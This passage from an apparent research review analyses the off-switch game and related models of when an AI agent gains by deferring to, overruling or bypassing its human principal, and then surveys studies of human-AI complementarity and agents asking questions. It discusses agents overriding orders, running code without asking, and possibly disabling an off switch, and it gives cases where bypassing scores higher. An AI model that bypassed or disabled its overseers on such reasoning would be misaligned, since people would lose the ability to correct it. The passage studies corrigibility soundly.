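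For example, if a principal has β = 1 and an act has m = 1, Δ is about 0.6 when s is 3 and about −0.26 when s is 0.25. The principal's judgment is equally good in both cases, but it is less useful to a better-informed agent.

The toddler in the self-driving car is an extreme case of the same kind, because the car has little doubt about what it should do, so s is low, and the toddler's β is very high.

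### Listening without deferring

An agent may be willing to hear the principal's opinion but not to be bound by it. Suppose that Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, whatever is at stake. Deferring is worth 40.5 − 41 × 0.02 = 39.68 to the more confident Rob, slightly less than the 40 it expects from booking at once. If Rob hears her answer but remains free to choose, it still expects 40, because it will book regardless of her answer. A "no" lowers the probability that she wants the room from 90% to about 16%. But a room she wants is worth 45 on average and one she doesn't want is worth −5, so booking still has an expected utility of about 2.8.

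As Neth explains, Rob satisfies all the conditions of Good's theorem here, and listening does no harm. Deferring is different because it takes away Rob's option to book anyway after hearing "no".

If the principal can only answer yes or no, an agent that would otherwise act refuses to defer only when a "no" wouldn't change its mind, which makes the answer worthless to it. An agent can gain more from listening when answers carry more detail. Suppose half of Alice's correct refusals are emphatic and none of her mistaken ones are. Rob does best to respect an emphatic refusal and override a hesitant one. That policy is worth about 40.2, more than booking at once or deferring, so Rob has a reason to consult Alice and a reason not to give her a veto.

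### Obedience and what it costs

The principal in the off-switch game only responds to proposals. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a principal who gives orders. At each step she orders an action, and the robot sees the order before choosing what to do. Both receive the same reward, a weighted sum of the action's features. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. She is noisily rational, meaning she is more likely to order good actions than bad ones but does not always order the best.

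Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra reward it expects over always obeying. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so it can do no better than the person giving the orders. They prove that if a robot updates its beliefs correctly on every order and acts on its average estimate of the weights, it never expects to do worse than an obedient robot. It does strictly better at some point unless the person is perfectly rational. Strictly speaking, this robot is asking rather than deferring, so we would expect this result from Good's theorem.

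In their simulations, the robot chose among ten actions with ten features, and β was 2. As the robot learned, its advantage grew and its obedience fell, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. When the human was less rational, the robot could eventually improve on her orders by more, but the improvement came more slowly because her orders were less informative.

These results assume that the robot has the right list of things the principal might care about. Suppose Rob's model of Alice includes only price and location, and there are three hotels: one cheap and remote, one expensive and central, and one halfway between them in both price and location. Whatever weights Alice gives to the two, one of the first two hotels will be at least as good for her as the third. If she orders the third because it has a lift, Rob can explain her order only as a mistake, and will book a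 different hotel.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less than it should have and could earn less than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but it still outperformed the blindly obedient one and reached the maximum advantage in the long run. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers who are unsure which features matter should include too many rather than too few.

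They also suggest a simpler way to estimate the weights: choose the ones that make the orders so far most likely, ignoring any prior belief. A robot that does this follows the first order whenever any robot acting on an estimate of the weights would. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, it also behaves the same way if it is wrong about β.

This lets the robot detect when features are missing. If its model is complete, it should agree with nearly every order when it judges that order as if it were the first. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey ten orders while it checked this, then keep obeying if it disagreed too often. It did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. However, ten orders probably wouldn't reveal a feature that affects only one in a thousand decisions, and some of these rare features could matter a great deal.

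A robot that distrusts an order could refuse it without substituting an action of its own, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to step into traffic. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model a human who can't tell harmful moves from harmless ones that don't reach her goal, and a follower that can tell them apart and may block any move. They show that if both play optimally, they reach the goal whenever a safe path exists, even though the follower gets no reward for reaching it.

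However, the follower earns a reward each time it blocks a harmful move, so it would prefer to stay in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where it can keep preventing harm forever and the human never reaches her goal. Their proof also assumes that the follower always recognises harm and that its surroundings don't change.

### An agent that learns from choices

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines the learning and the veto in one model. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other player acts on it. Here the message is the principal's past choices between pairs of options. The agent estimates her utility function from these choices, then either replaces the status quo with something new, keeps it, or lets her decide. Her choices contain random errors, both in the message and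 in the final decision.

Their results agree with those of the original game:

| | Agent is certain of her utilities | Agent is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Principal never errs | Deferring is as good as any alternative | Deferring is best |
| Principal sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on her errors and the agent's uncertainty |

If sending messages reduces the agent's utility, the certain agent stops deferring even to a perfect principal, because it already has the answer it would be asking for. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise a human who values her off switch not to penalise the agent for communicating with her.

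They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent received 30 error-prone choices and used one of four methods to learn from them. One method kept only a best estimate of the principal's utilities, as a standard neural network would, and the agent using it never deferred. The other three kept some measure of uncertainty and led to broadly similar decisions. The theory already implies that an agent without uncertainty won't defer to a fallible human, so the simulations mainly show that rough estimates of uncertainty are probably good enough.

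Benavoli and colleagues criticise the earlier model of Wängberg and colleagues for treating an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. With only two options, this assumption doesn't change the payoffs, since a wrong choice has the same result whatever the reason for it. They also make a better objection, that the agent in that model never learns the principal's preferences from her actions.

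A principal may also seem less reliable than she is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who has to choose between two options she can't rank. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An agent that assumes she has a complete ranking will mistake the reversal for an error, and so will have less reason to defer to her. Developers often collect preference data for language models by making people choose one of two answers, so this problem could easily arise in practice. The remedy is to let people say that they can't choose.

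### Where the agent's confidence comes from

It may seem that an agent should not defer to a principal who is probably mistaken. If Rob wants what is best for Alice and has good reason to think her "no" is a mistake, he is right to book the room, just as the car is right to ignore the toddler.

Neth accepts this if Rob's prior belief is reasonable. But Rob's judgment that Alice is mistaken depends on that prior as well as on her reliability. If Alice errs at random 10% of the time, the Rob with a range from −40 to 60 will defer to her, and the Rob with a range from −10 to 90 will overrule her. If the first range is accurate, the second Rob still expects to gain 3.6 by booking without consulting her, but that decision leaves her 5.4 worse off on average.

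This is a problem for the off-switch game, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the agent uncertain so that nobody would have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. Neth argues that a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. Neth also does not think designers should make the agent ignore the possibility of misleading answers, because an agent needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation and bluffing.

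Neth's more serious example, borrowed from Stuart Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An agent confident that people would accept this might go ahead without asking. Neth says a single such failure could be catastrophic, and sees no good reason to think these failures would be extremely rare, since people often give misleading signals about what they want.

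Neth is right that deference is no longer guaranteed, but how often it would fail in practice is much less clear. People who misjudge hotel rooms may be very reliable about the colour of the sky, and a large possible loss makes even an unreliable veto worth having. But the agent has to give that loss some weight. If its prior leaves out the possibility that people would hate an orange sky, it won't defer to anyone who might be wrong, however reliable they are.

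Designers could try to make the agent less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulations where the agent received a noisy measurement of a customer's preferences. Extra uncertainty strengthened the agent's incentive to wait for approval, but the agent was most useful to the customer when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss of usefulness was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from, because a very unsure agent cannot tell which one to propose. Extra uncertainty could therefore make a highly capable agent much less useful, since it is likely to have many actions available.

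Such an agent might also find other ways to learn what the principal wants. In the off-switch game, the principal's decision is the agent's only source of this information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable its off switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

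## When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the principal knows every relevant fact that the agent knows. That is unlikely when the agent is far more capable. It may have read files the principal has never opened or inspected a shelf she can't see, so she has to judge its proposals without those facts. Garber and colleagues changed the game to allow for this and found that an agent can have good reason to bypass a principal even when she reasons perfectly and shares its goals.

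### Private observations and redundancy

In the partially observable off-switch game, the agent has the same three moves as in the original, and both players still receive the same payoff. But the payoff now depends on a state of the world that each may observe only in part.

Garber and colleagues look for the pair of plans, one for each player, that gives the highest expected payoff. They assume that both players reason perfectly and know the probabilities and payoffs, that the principal can reply without lowering the payoff, and that the game lasts one round. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes their game as the most general variant of the off-switch game and adapts it for designing corrigible agents.

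The main result concerns redundant observations. If S is the state, A is what the agent observes and H is what the human principal observes, the agent's observations are redundant when

P(S | H, A) = P(S | H).

The agent's observations are redundant if they add no information about the state to what the principal has observed. Garber and colleagues prove that in this case the agent can always defer without lowering the best achievable payoff. If the principal's observations are the redundant ones, the agent never needs to defer. Both results hold even if neither party knows the whole state.

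The proof is simplest when the agent can work out exactly what the principal has seen. In any best pair of plans, wherever the agent would wait, it can predict her reply, so it can instead act if she would approve and shut down if she wouldn't. The outcome is the same, and she never has to reply. Likewise, if she can work out what the agent has seen, she can make every choice it would have made.

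Redundant observations can also be a noisy version of what the other player sees. Suppose the agent sees a noisy version of the principal's observations. If it saw an exact copy instead, always deferring would be optimal, by the argument above. Adding noise to that copy can't raise the agent's best achievable payoff, and it doesn't change the payoff from always deferring, because the principal still sees the same things. Always deferring is therefore still optimal.

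This is the central result for an agent that knows far more than its principal. In the original game, the agent stops gaining from deference when it becomes certain. Here it can be very unsure whether an act is good and still gain nothing from deferring, because the principal has nothing to add. Suppose a survey system doesn't know whether there is water under a field. If the landowner knows nothing about the field that the system doesn't, and the system knows what a dry well would cost her, her approval can't improve its choice of where to drill.

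An agent can still gain by deferring to the principal if she knows one relevant thing that it doesn't, however much more it knows overall. Two sources of evidence can also be much more useful together than separately. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If the doctor and the AI rely on independent evidence, two flags raise it to 83%.

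*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a measure that can be used to test whether a human's decisions are redundant given an AI's predictions. It compares the best payoff achievable with the predictions alone to the best payoff achievable with both. If the two are equal, the human's decisions do not improve the best achievable payoff.

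### The File Deletion game

Most cases lie between these extremes, and Garber and colleagues illustrate them with an agent that has some code for deleting files from a user's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the user knows which. The code works on only one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

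| | Legacy code (made for 1.0) | Modern code (made for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the newer one.

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code she has been offered. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on average on version 2.0, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

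Under the best plan, the agent runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The user still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Agent always decides alone | 1/2 |
| Agent always waits | 1 |
| Agent runs legacy code and waits with modern code | 7/4 |
| Both know the version and the code | 2 |

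The deference value Δ therefore depends on the type of code. With modern code, deferring is worth 2.5 and the best the agent can do alone is worth 0, so Δ is 2.5. With legacy code, deferring is worth −0.5 and running the code is worth 1, so Δ is −1.5.

The agent bypasses the user when it runs legacy code, even though it thinks there is a 50% chance that the code won't work. It does so because a user who doesn't know that the code is legacy would get the decision wrong every time, even with faultless reasoning. Her veto is harmful because she would refuse the code on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it doesn't.

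### Deferral as a message

A request for approval can carry information even if the agent can't say anything else. If the user knows the agent's plan, she can tell from being consulted that the code is modern. In the File Deletion game this doesn't change her decision, but in another of Garber and colleagues' examples it does.

We can turn their abstract example into a story about a birthday present. A shop has either a book or a game in stock, and only the agent knows which. The child's aunt has already bought one or the other, and only the principal knows which. Buying a different present is worth 2, and buying a duplicate is worth −1. A principal who draws no inference from being asked will always approve, because the average payoff is 0.5.

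They do better if they agree that the agent will buy a book without asking but ask before buying a game. When it asks, the principal knows that the present is a game, and she refuses if the aunt has already bought one. The expected payoff rises to 0.75. This works only because the agent sometimes doesn't ask, since she would learn nothing from its request if it asked every time.

### When a better-informed principal gets less deference

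It would be natural to expect an agent to defer more when the principal learns more. A variant of the file example shows that it may defer less. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system, and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A (made for 1.0 and 2.0) | Code B (made for 1.1 and 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

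Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If that digit is 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses. If it is 2, she approves. The agent does best by always waiting, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose she can see the full number. The average payoff on version 1.1 is +0.5, so she approves there too, which is right for code B but wrong for code A. The expected payoff is 7/6 if the agent always waits, but 4/3 if it runs code A immediately and waits only with code B. Seeing the full number has made the user a better judge of code B but a worse judge of code A, and the agent now consults her half as often.

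Making the agent less informed can also make it defer less. In another of their examples, an agent can fix bugs for either a novice or an expert programmer. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it defers unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it defers only when there are few.

However, Garber and colleagues show that the payoff from the best plans never falls when either player observes more, which extends the idea behind Good's theorem to two players. If the payoff captures everything the principal cares about, she should welcome an agent that bypasses her in these cases. Garber and colleagues are concerned because the payoff may leave out part of what she wants, and she can't correct the omission if the agent doesn't consult her. They leave open how often these situations arise in practice.

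### Narrow channels

Letting the players exchange messages also never lowers the best achievable payoff, but a limited channel can make the agent defer less. In one example, the agent makes one of three observations. Two are rare, with a 5% probability each, and after either one the act could be very good or very bad, depending on what the principal knows. After the common observation, less is at stake and the act is good on average.

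| Different messages the agent can send | Best plan | How often it defers | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always defer | 100% | 7.5 |
| Two | Report which rare observation it made, and act alone after the common one | 10% | 9.9 |
| Three | Report everything and always defer | 100% | 10.4 |

With two messages, the agent does best by using both for the rare observations. If it also deferred after the common observation, it would have to send the same message for that observation as for a rare one, and the principal couldn't tell them apart. These figures include an increase of half in one payoff, because with Garber and colleagues' original numbers, always deferring does equally well in the middle row.

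A channel from the principal to the agent can have the opposite effect, making the agent defer more. In another example, the agent defers in 20% of cases when the principal can't tell it anything, and in 40% when she can first send it one of two messages. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.3.

In these models, both players send a single message at the same time. A conversation can achieve much more. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) studies parties that know different features of the same case and exchange only their predictions. Under fairly weak conditions, they can pool their information in a few rounds. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) proves that a person and a model can reach agreement even if each names only the action they think best. *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two parties with limited computing power can still probably reach approximate agreement after a conversation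 of reasonable length.

### When either side can tell the other everything

If the agent can send a different message for each thing it might observe, it can tell the principal everything it knows and then always defer to her at no loss. Likewise, if she can tell the agent everything she knows, it can always decide for itself at no loss. In the File Deletion game, the payoff is 2 whether the user tells the agent her version number or the agent tells her which code it has.

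Knowing more is therefore not in itself a reason for an agent that shares the principal's goals to stop deferring, because it can explain what it knows and let the principal decide. Garber and colleagues' result that the agent should run legacy code without asking holds only if the agent cannot say the word "legacy".

This shows only that deferring is no worse than asking, not that it is better. If communication takes any time or effort, the two should choose whichever direction takes less. When the agent knows much more, the principal will often be the one to inform the agent, because she has less to tell. A capable agent might not need even that, since most software can look up a version number, which would make the user's observation redundant.

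The agent only has to pass on what bears on the decision, which may be very little. Some of what the principal knows, such as her own preferences, may be hard to put into words. In that case it is easier for the agent to explain the proposal and let her decide.

### When the principal can't use what she is told

All this assumes that the principal reasons as well as the agent. If the user doesn't know what "modern code" means, telling her which type she has been offered doesn't change the expected payoff of always waiting, which is still 1, and the agent again does better to run legacy code without asking. The agent might avoid the problem by describing consequences instead, for example that the code would crash version 1.0.

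A principal can also understand what she is told but combine it badly with what she already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that for common measures of error, such as squared error,

gain from advice = value of the new information − cost of misusing it.

The paper focuses on people who treat an AI's advice as independent of their own evidence, and so count any shared evidence twice. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the overlap is more than half and the AI is weak enough, the person makes worse decisions with the advice than without it.

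Most of a far better-informed agent's evidence is new to the principal, so its advice will usually help her. But she may still do worse than the agent would alone. Suppose she is estimating a quantity from four test results, and the agent has 16, including her four. Her prior belief carries as much weight as one result, and each result has a variance of 1. The average squared error is 0.2 if she decides alone and 0.059 if the agent decides. If the agent tells her the average of its results, her error is also 0.059 if she counts each result once, but it rises to 0.066 if she counts her own four twice.

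Deferring to her therefore increases the error by about 12%. If the agent had 100 results, including her four, the increase would be only about 3.5%, because she would rightly give her own results little weight. Double-counting is a fairly minor problem when the agent's lead is very large and the principal knows how reliable the agent is. It is a much more serious problem if the principal doesn't understand the agent at all.

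The best plans can be hard to find, even for perfect reasoners. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair of plans reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method for doing so is known. In a complicated situation, the agent and the principal may have to settle for plans that are good but not the best.

### Knowing how the two sides' knowledge fits together

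Choosing the best plan also requires knowing how often each combination of observations occurs. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows what can happen without this knowledge. In the paper, two or more parties each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and a fixed rule turns these probabilities into a decision. Each party is calibrated, so when it gives a probability of 95%, for example, the answer is yes 95% of the time.

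Peng and colleagues prove that any such rule will sometimes be less accurate than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. To see why, suppose an agent gives each of 100 proposals a 95% chance of being safe, and five turn out to be unsafe. The principal has doubts about eight of the 100. Her doubts are very useful if those eight include all five unsafe proposals, but if they include none, heeding her doubts would only block safe ones. The agent's 95% is correct in both cases, so it doesn't show how much weight her doubts deserve.

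The one exception is when a calibrated party is completely certain. It is then always right, so it can safely overrule the other. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious errors. For a much less informed principal, this could mean vetoing an act only when she is certain it is wrong. The theorem doesn't rule out a better method if the parties can use past cases to learn when each of them tends to be right.

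### A robot that knows the danger and an operator who knows the stakes

Tong divides the knowledge in a particularly natural way: the principal knows her preferences, and the agent knows the quality of its proposals. In each round, a fixed policy proposes an act, whatever the agent knows about it. The agent either goes ahead or defers at a cost, and the principal either trusts the proposal or steps in. Tong calls this a contextual-bandit game, which means that each round starts afresh, with no physical effects left over from earlier rounds. The payoff from an act is

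Σ P(outcome, given what the agent knows) × (value of that outcome to the principal).

The robot in Tong's warehouse knows that the shelf is bad. Retrieving the item has an expected value of −840 for the operator, with a 70% chance of toppling the stack (−1,000) and a 20% chance of dropping the item (−700). But the robot doesn't know her preferences. It thinks there is a 50% chance that she is a different type of operator, who wouldn't want to stop the retrieval even on a bad shelf. Deferring lowers the payoff by 100.

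Suppose both of them understand that the robot defers only when the shelf is bad. A request then amounts to a warning, and an operator who minds the danger will stop the retrieval. On a bad shelf, deferring rather than going ahead gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. It pays whenever

P(she minds) × 840 > 100,

which requires a probability above about 12%. How likely she thought a bad shelf was beforehand makes no difference, because the request tells her that the shelf is bad.

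Now suppose she doesn't treat the request as a warning. She then approves the retrieval, because she puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30% and would step in only if it were above about 34%. The robot can foresee her approval, so it avoids the loss from deferring and goes ahead. Tong's main result is that the two achieve less than they could because their communication isn't credible. Both want to avoid the accident, and between them they know enough to do so, but the request doesn't convey the danger.

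Tong also studies repeated rounds, in which the operator can learn from accidents. With the warehouse numbers, one retrieval from a bad shelf is enough, because every possible outcome would raise her estimate above 34%. The robot could also defer from the start, hoping that she will later recognise its requests as warnings. Tong shows that this can be better than always going ahead. But Tong assumes that the operator takes a request into account only from the next round, so the first retrieval goes ahead anyway. In this example, the early request costs 100, and she learns nothing from it that she wouldn't learn from the accident.

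The exact results are for a single round with two types of operator and two types of shelf, and assume that the operator's type is independent of the shelf's type. Tong doesn't find the best policy for repeated rounds, or for a warehouse in which a toppled stack stays toppled.

The robot's inability to cancel its own proposal is probably a more important limitation. If it could cancel a dangerous retrieval for a payoff of 0, it would gain from deferring only if the other type of operator valued that retrieval at more than 200. Few operators would value a retrieval that highly when it has a 70% chance of toppling the stack, so a robot that could cancel would usually do so without asking.

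## How much a weaker partner's input adds in measured cases

Chess was an early test of whether a weaker partner can improve a stronger one. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner probably adds little.

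*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments on other tasks, the result depended mainly on which partner was better. When the person was better than the AI, the combination gained about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding the person made the result about 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

Newer studies mostly agree, and several also report how often people correct an AI's wrong answers and how often they spoil its right ones. These rates are d and f in the reliability threshold, q × d × L > (1 − q) × f × G, where q is the chance that the agent is wrong. If every mistake matters equally, the principal meets the threshold when she corrects more answers than she spoils.

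### Clinicians who can overrule an AI

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The X-ray and colorectal studies used real AI systems, and the other five used simulated ones. Their counts give q, d and f directly:

| Study | AI wrong (q) | AI errors corrected (d) | Right answers spoiled (f) | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI |
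|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20% | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 17% | 49% | 16% | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 19% | 39% | 10% | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 27% | 42% | 5% | 77% | 73% | 80% |

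The clinicians improved on the AI in the three studies where they were slightly more accurate than it. In the other four, the AI would have done better alone. The AI gave the knee radiologists four times as many right answers as wrong ones. They corrected 203 of its errors, about two-thirds of the total, but made the overall result worse because they also changed 249 right answers to wrong ones.

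Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it. The figures can also be explained without discouragement, because a more accurate AI leaves clinicians fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they might change to wrong ones. The knee radiologists corrected a larger share of errors than the clinicians in the colitis and colorectal studies, so they had not stopped trying to correct the AI.

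Accuracy also counts all mistakes as equally bad. If the knee AI's errors were about 23% more harmful than the ones the radiologists introduced, consulting them would have been worthwhile. That could easily happen if the AI tended to miss injuries and the radiologists tended to raise false alarms. The required difference is largest in the bleeding study, at about 70%.

Trials with language models give similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six cases each. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, those who couldn't scored 74%, and the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. These scores measure only the net effect of the doctors' corrections and mistakes. The doctors also decided how to use the model, so some of the loss may come from not asking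 it for advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with an AI than with conventional resources, but again not clearly better than the AI alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When a doctor had been wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 64% of the time, so about a third of the model's useful corrections went unused.

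A supporting citation raised doctors' adoption of right answers from 34% to 77%, but it lowered their resistance to wrong answers, which is part of d, from 92% to 35%. At these rates a citation helps only if the model is right in more than about 57% of its disagreements with the doctor.

### Finding the errors a person would catch

A stronger agent could act alone on most questions and defer to a person where the person is more likely to be right, if it could tell which questions those were.

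*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared human raters with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet on 3,957 questions. Many were about safety, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. The study used 416 paid raters and took the most common answer among three of them for each question. The raters were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Sonnet was therefore wrong on about 35% of questions (q). The raters were right on 37% of those (d) and wrong on 24% of the questions Sonnet got right (f).

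A perfect judge of which side to trust would have scored 78.0%, but none of the methods that Shi and colleagues tried came close. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than always using the better of the two sources. The questions were also unusually hard, because the team chose datasets on which models scored below 70%, so q would be smaller on most work.

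Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found even less to gain when the gap between the model and the humans was wider. On 952 test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from untrained raters was right 49.9% of the time. The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which implies that d was about 29% and f about 40%. The best rule for choosing between them left at least 93% of questions to the model and gained 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at showing where it was wrong.

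People's judgments can still add something that another AI's can't. In the safety study, the raters' errors correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with those of Google's Gemini (0.60), so a second strong model may be more redundant than a weaker human.

But raters can easily lose this independence. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons for each, d fell from 37% to 21% and f fell from 24% to about 16%. Overall accuracy barely changed, so looking only at the average would have missed the lost corrections. On unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The result is worse overall if approving an unsafe plan is much worse than blocking a safe one. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove that the suggestions caused the change.

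*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a better result from fact-checking. Choosing between the raters' and an AI's answers by their confidence gave 90.3% accuracy, higher than either alone. With practice, the raters' accuracy without the AI rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, seeing the evidence the AI had found no longer helped them, and seeing its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

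### Information about what the person wants

A better AI could, at least in principle, answer all these questions for itself, but it would find it harder to work out what a user wants without being told. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much this knowledge helps. They removed one piece of information from the instructions for each of 84 tasks, then gave it to the agent at different points in the work.

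On one set of tasks that required agents to use software tools, the agents had these chances of succeeding at least once in three attempts:

| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

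These figures measure the value of a perfect answer (q × L) and how quickly that value falls with delay. Learning the goal early nearly doubled the agents' success, but learning it after 70% of the work was done did not help. Information about the data lost its value more slowly, probably because agents could find some of it by exploring. The answers were always correct and getting them carried no penalty, so the figures are an upper limit on the benefit of asking. The samples were also small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information.

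Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether to ask questions, in 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work, and Claude 50%. If the table's pattern holds for office tasks, that is too late to recover most of the value of knowing the goal.

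Making an agent ask earlier doesn't necessarily help. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users of different ages and backgrounds requested the same 74 web tasks in their own words. The average share of requirements met by nine models fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the users' requests. Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine, to ask at least one question before acting, and its score on the users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421.

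One reason is that the agents asked poor questions. In the main experiment, only 24% of their 609 questions were about something the user had left out. The agents also had less to learn than the drop in scores suggests. In about 60% of the runs that lost points, the agent tried to do what the user asked but got it wrong. Only 17% of those runs lost points solely because of requirements the user never mentioned.

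The scoring may also understate the value of asking. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask about the original instructions, its score on tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user replied with constraints that the instructions didn't contain. Li and colleagues scored the result against the original instructions, so an agent could lose points for doing what its user had just told it to do. A real user with those constraints might well want the agent to ask.

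Agents can learn to ask better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask only questions relevant to a software task and that a typical user could answer. It matched GPT-5's success with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

### When deployed agents stop, and what it costs

Data from real users show what agents ask about, but not whether the answers help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 completed turns of its coding agent, Claude Code. The most common reasons for stopping were:

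| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Nearly half of Claude Code's stops involve vague requests or choices between approaches, which largely concern what the user wants. An agent with better tools and wider permissions could probably avoid many of the stops for test results and access. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, as we would expect if it stopped when unsure. But Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

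Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds a similar division in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time when users knew little about the subject, and 28% to 33% of the time when they had at least intermediate knowledge. The comparison adjusts for the type and value of the work. However, Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a user whose session went smoothly may have looked more expert.

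Few of these studies measure what the agent loses by consulting. The doctors in the 2024 trial spent about nine minutes on each case, with or without the model, which would be a long delay for an AI that can answer in seconds. Raters in the safety study often took much longer with an AI's help and did not consistently become more accurate.

Better timing can reduce the burden of asking. An agent that asks early can keep working on other parts of its task while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a policy that coordinated questions from several agents sharing one person reduced total cost by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

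### An agent that follows a tool too closely

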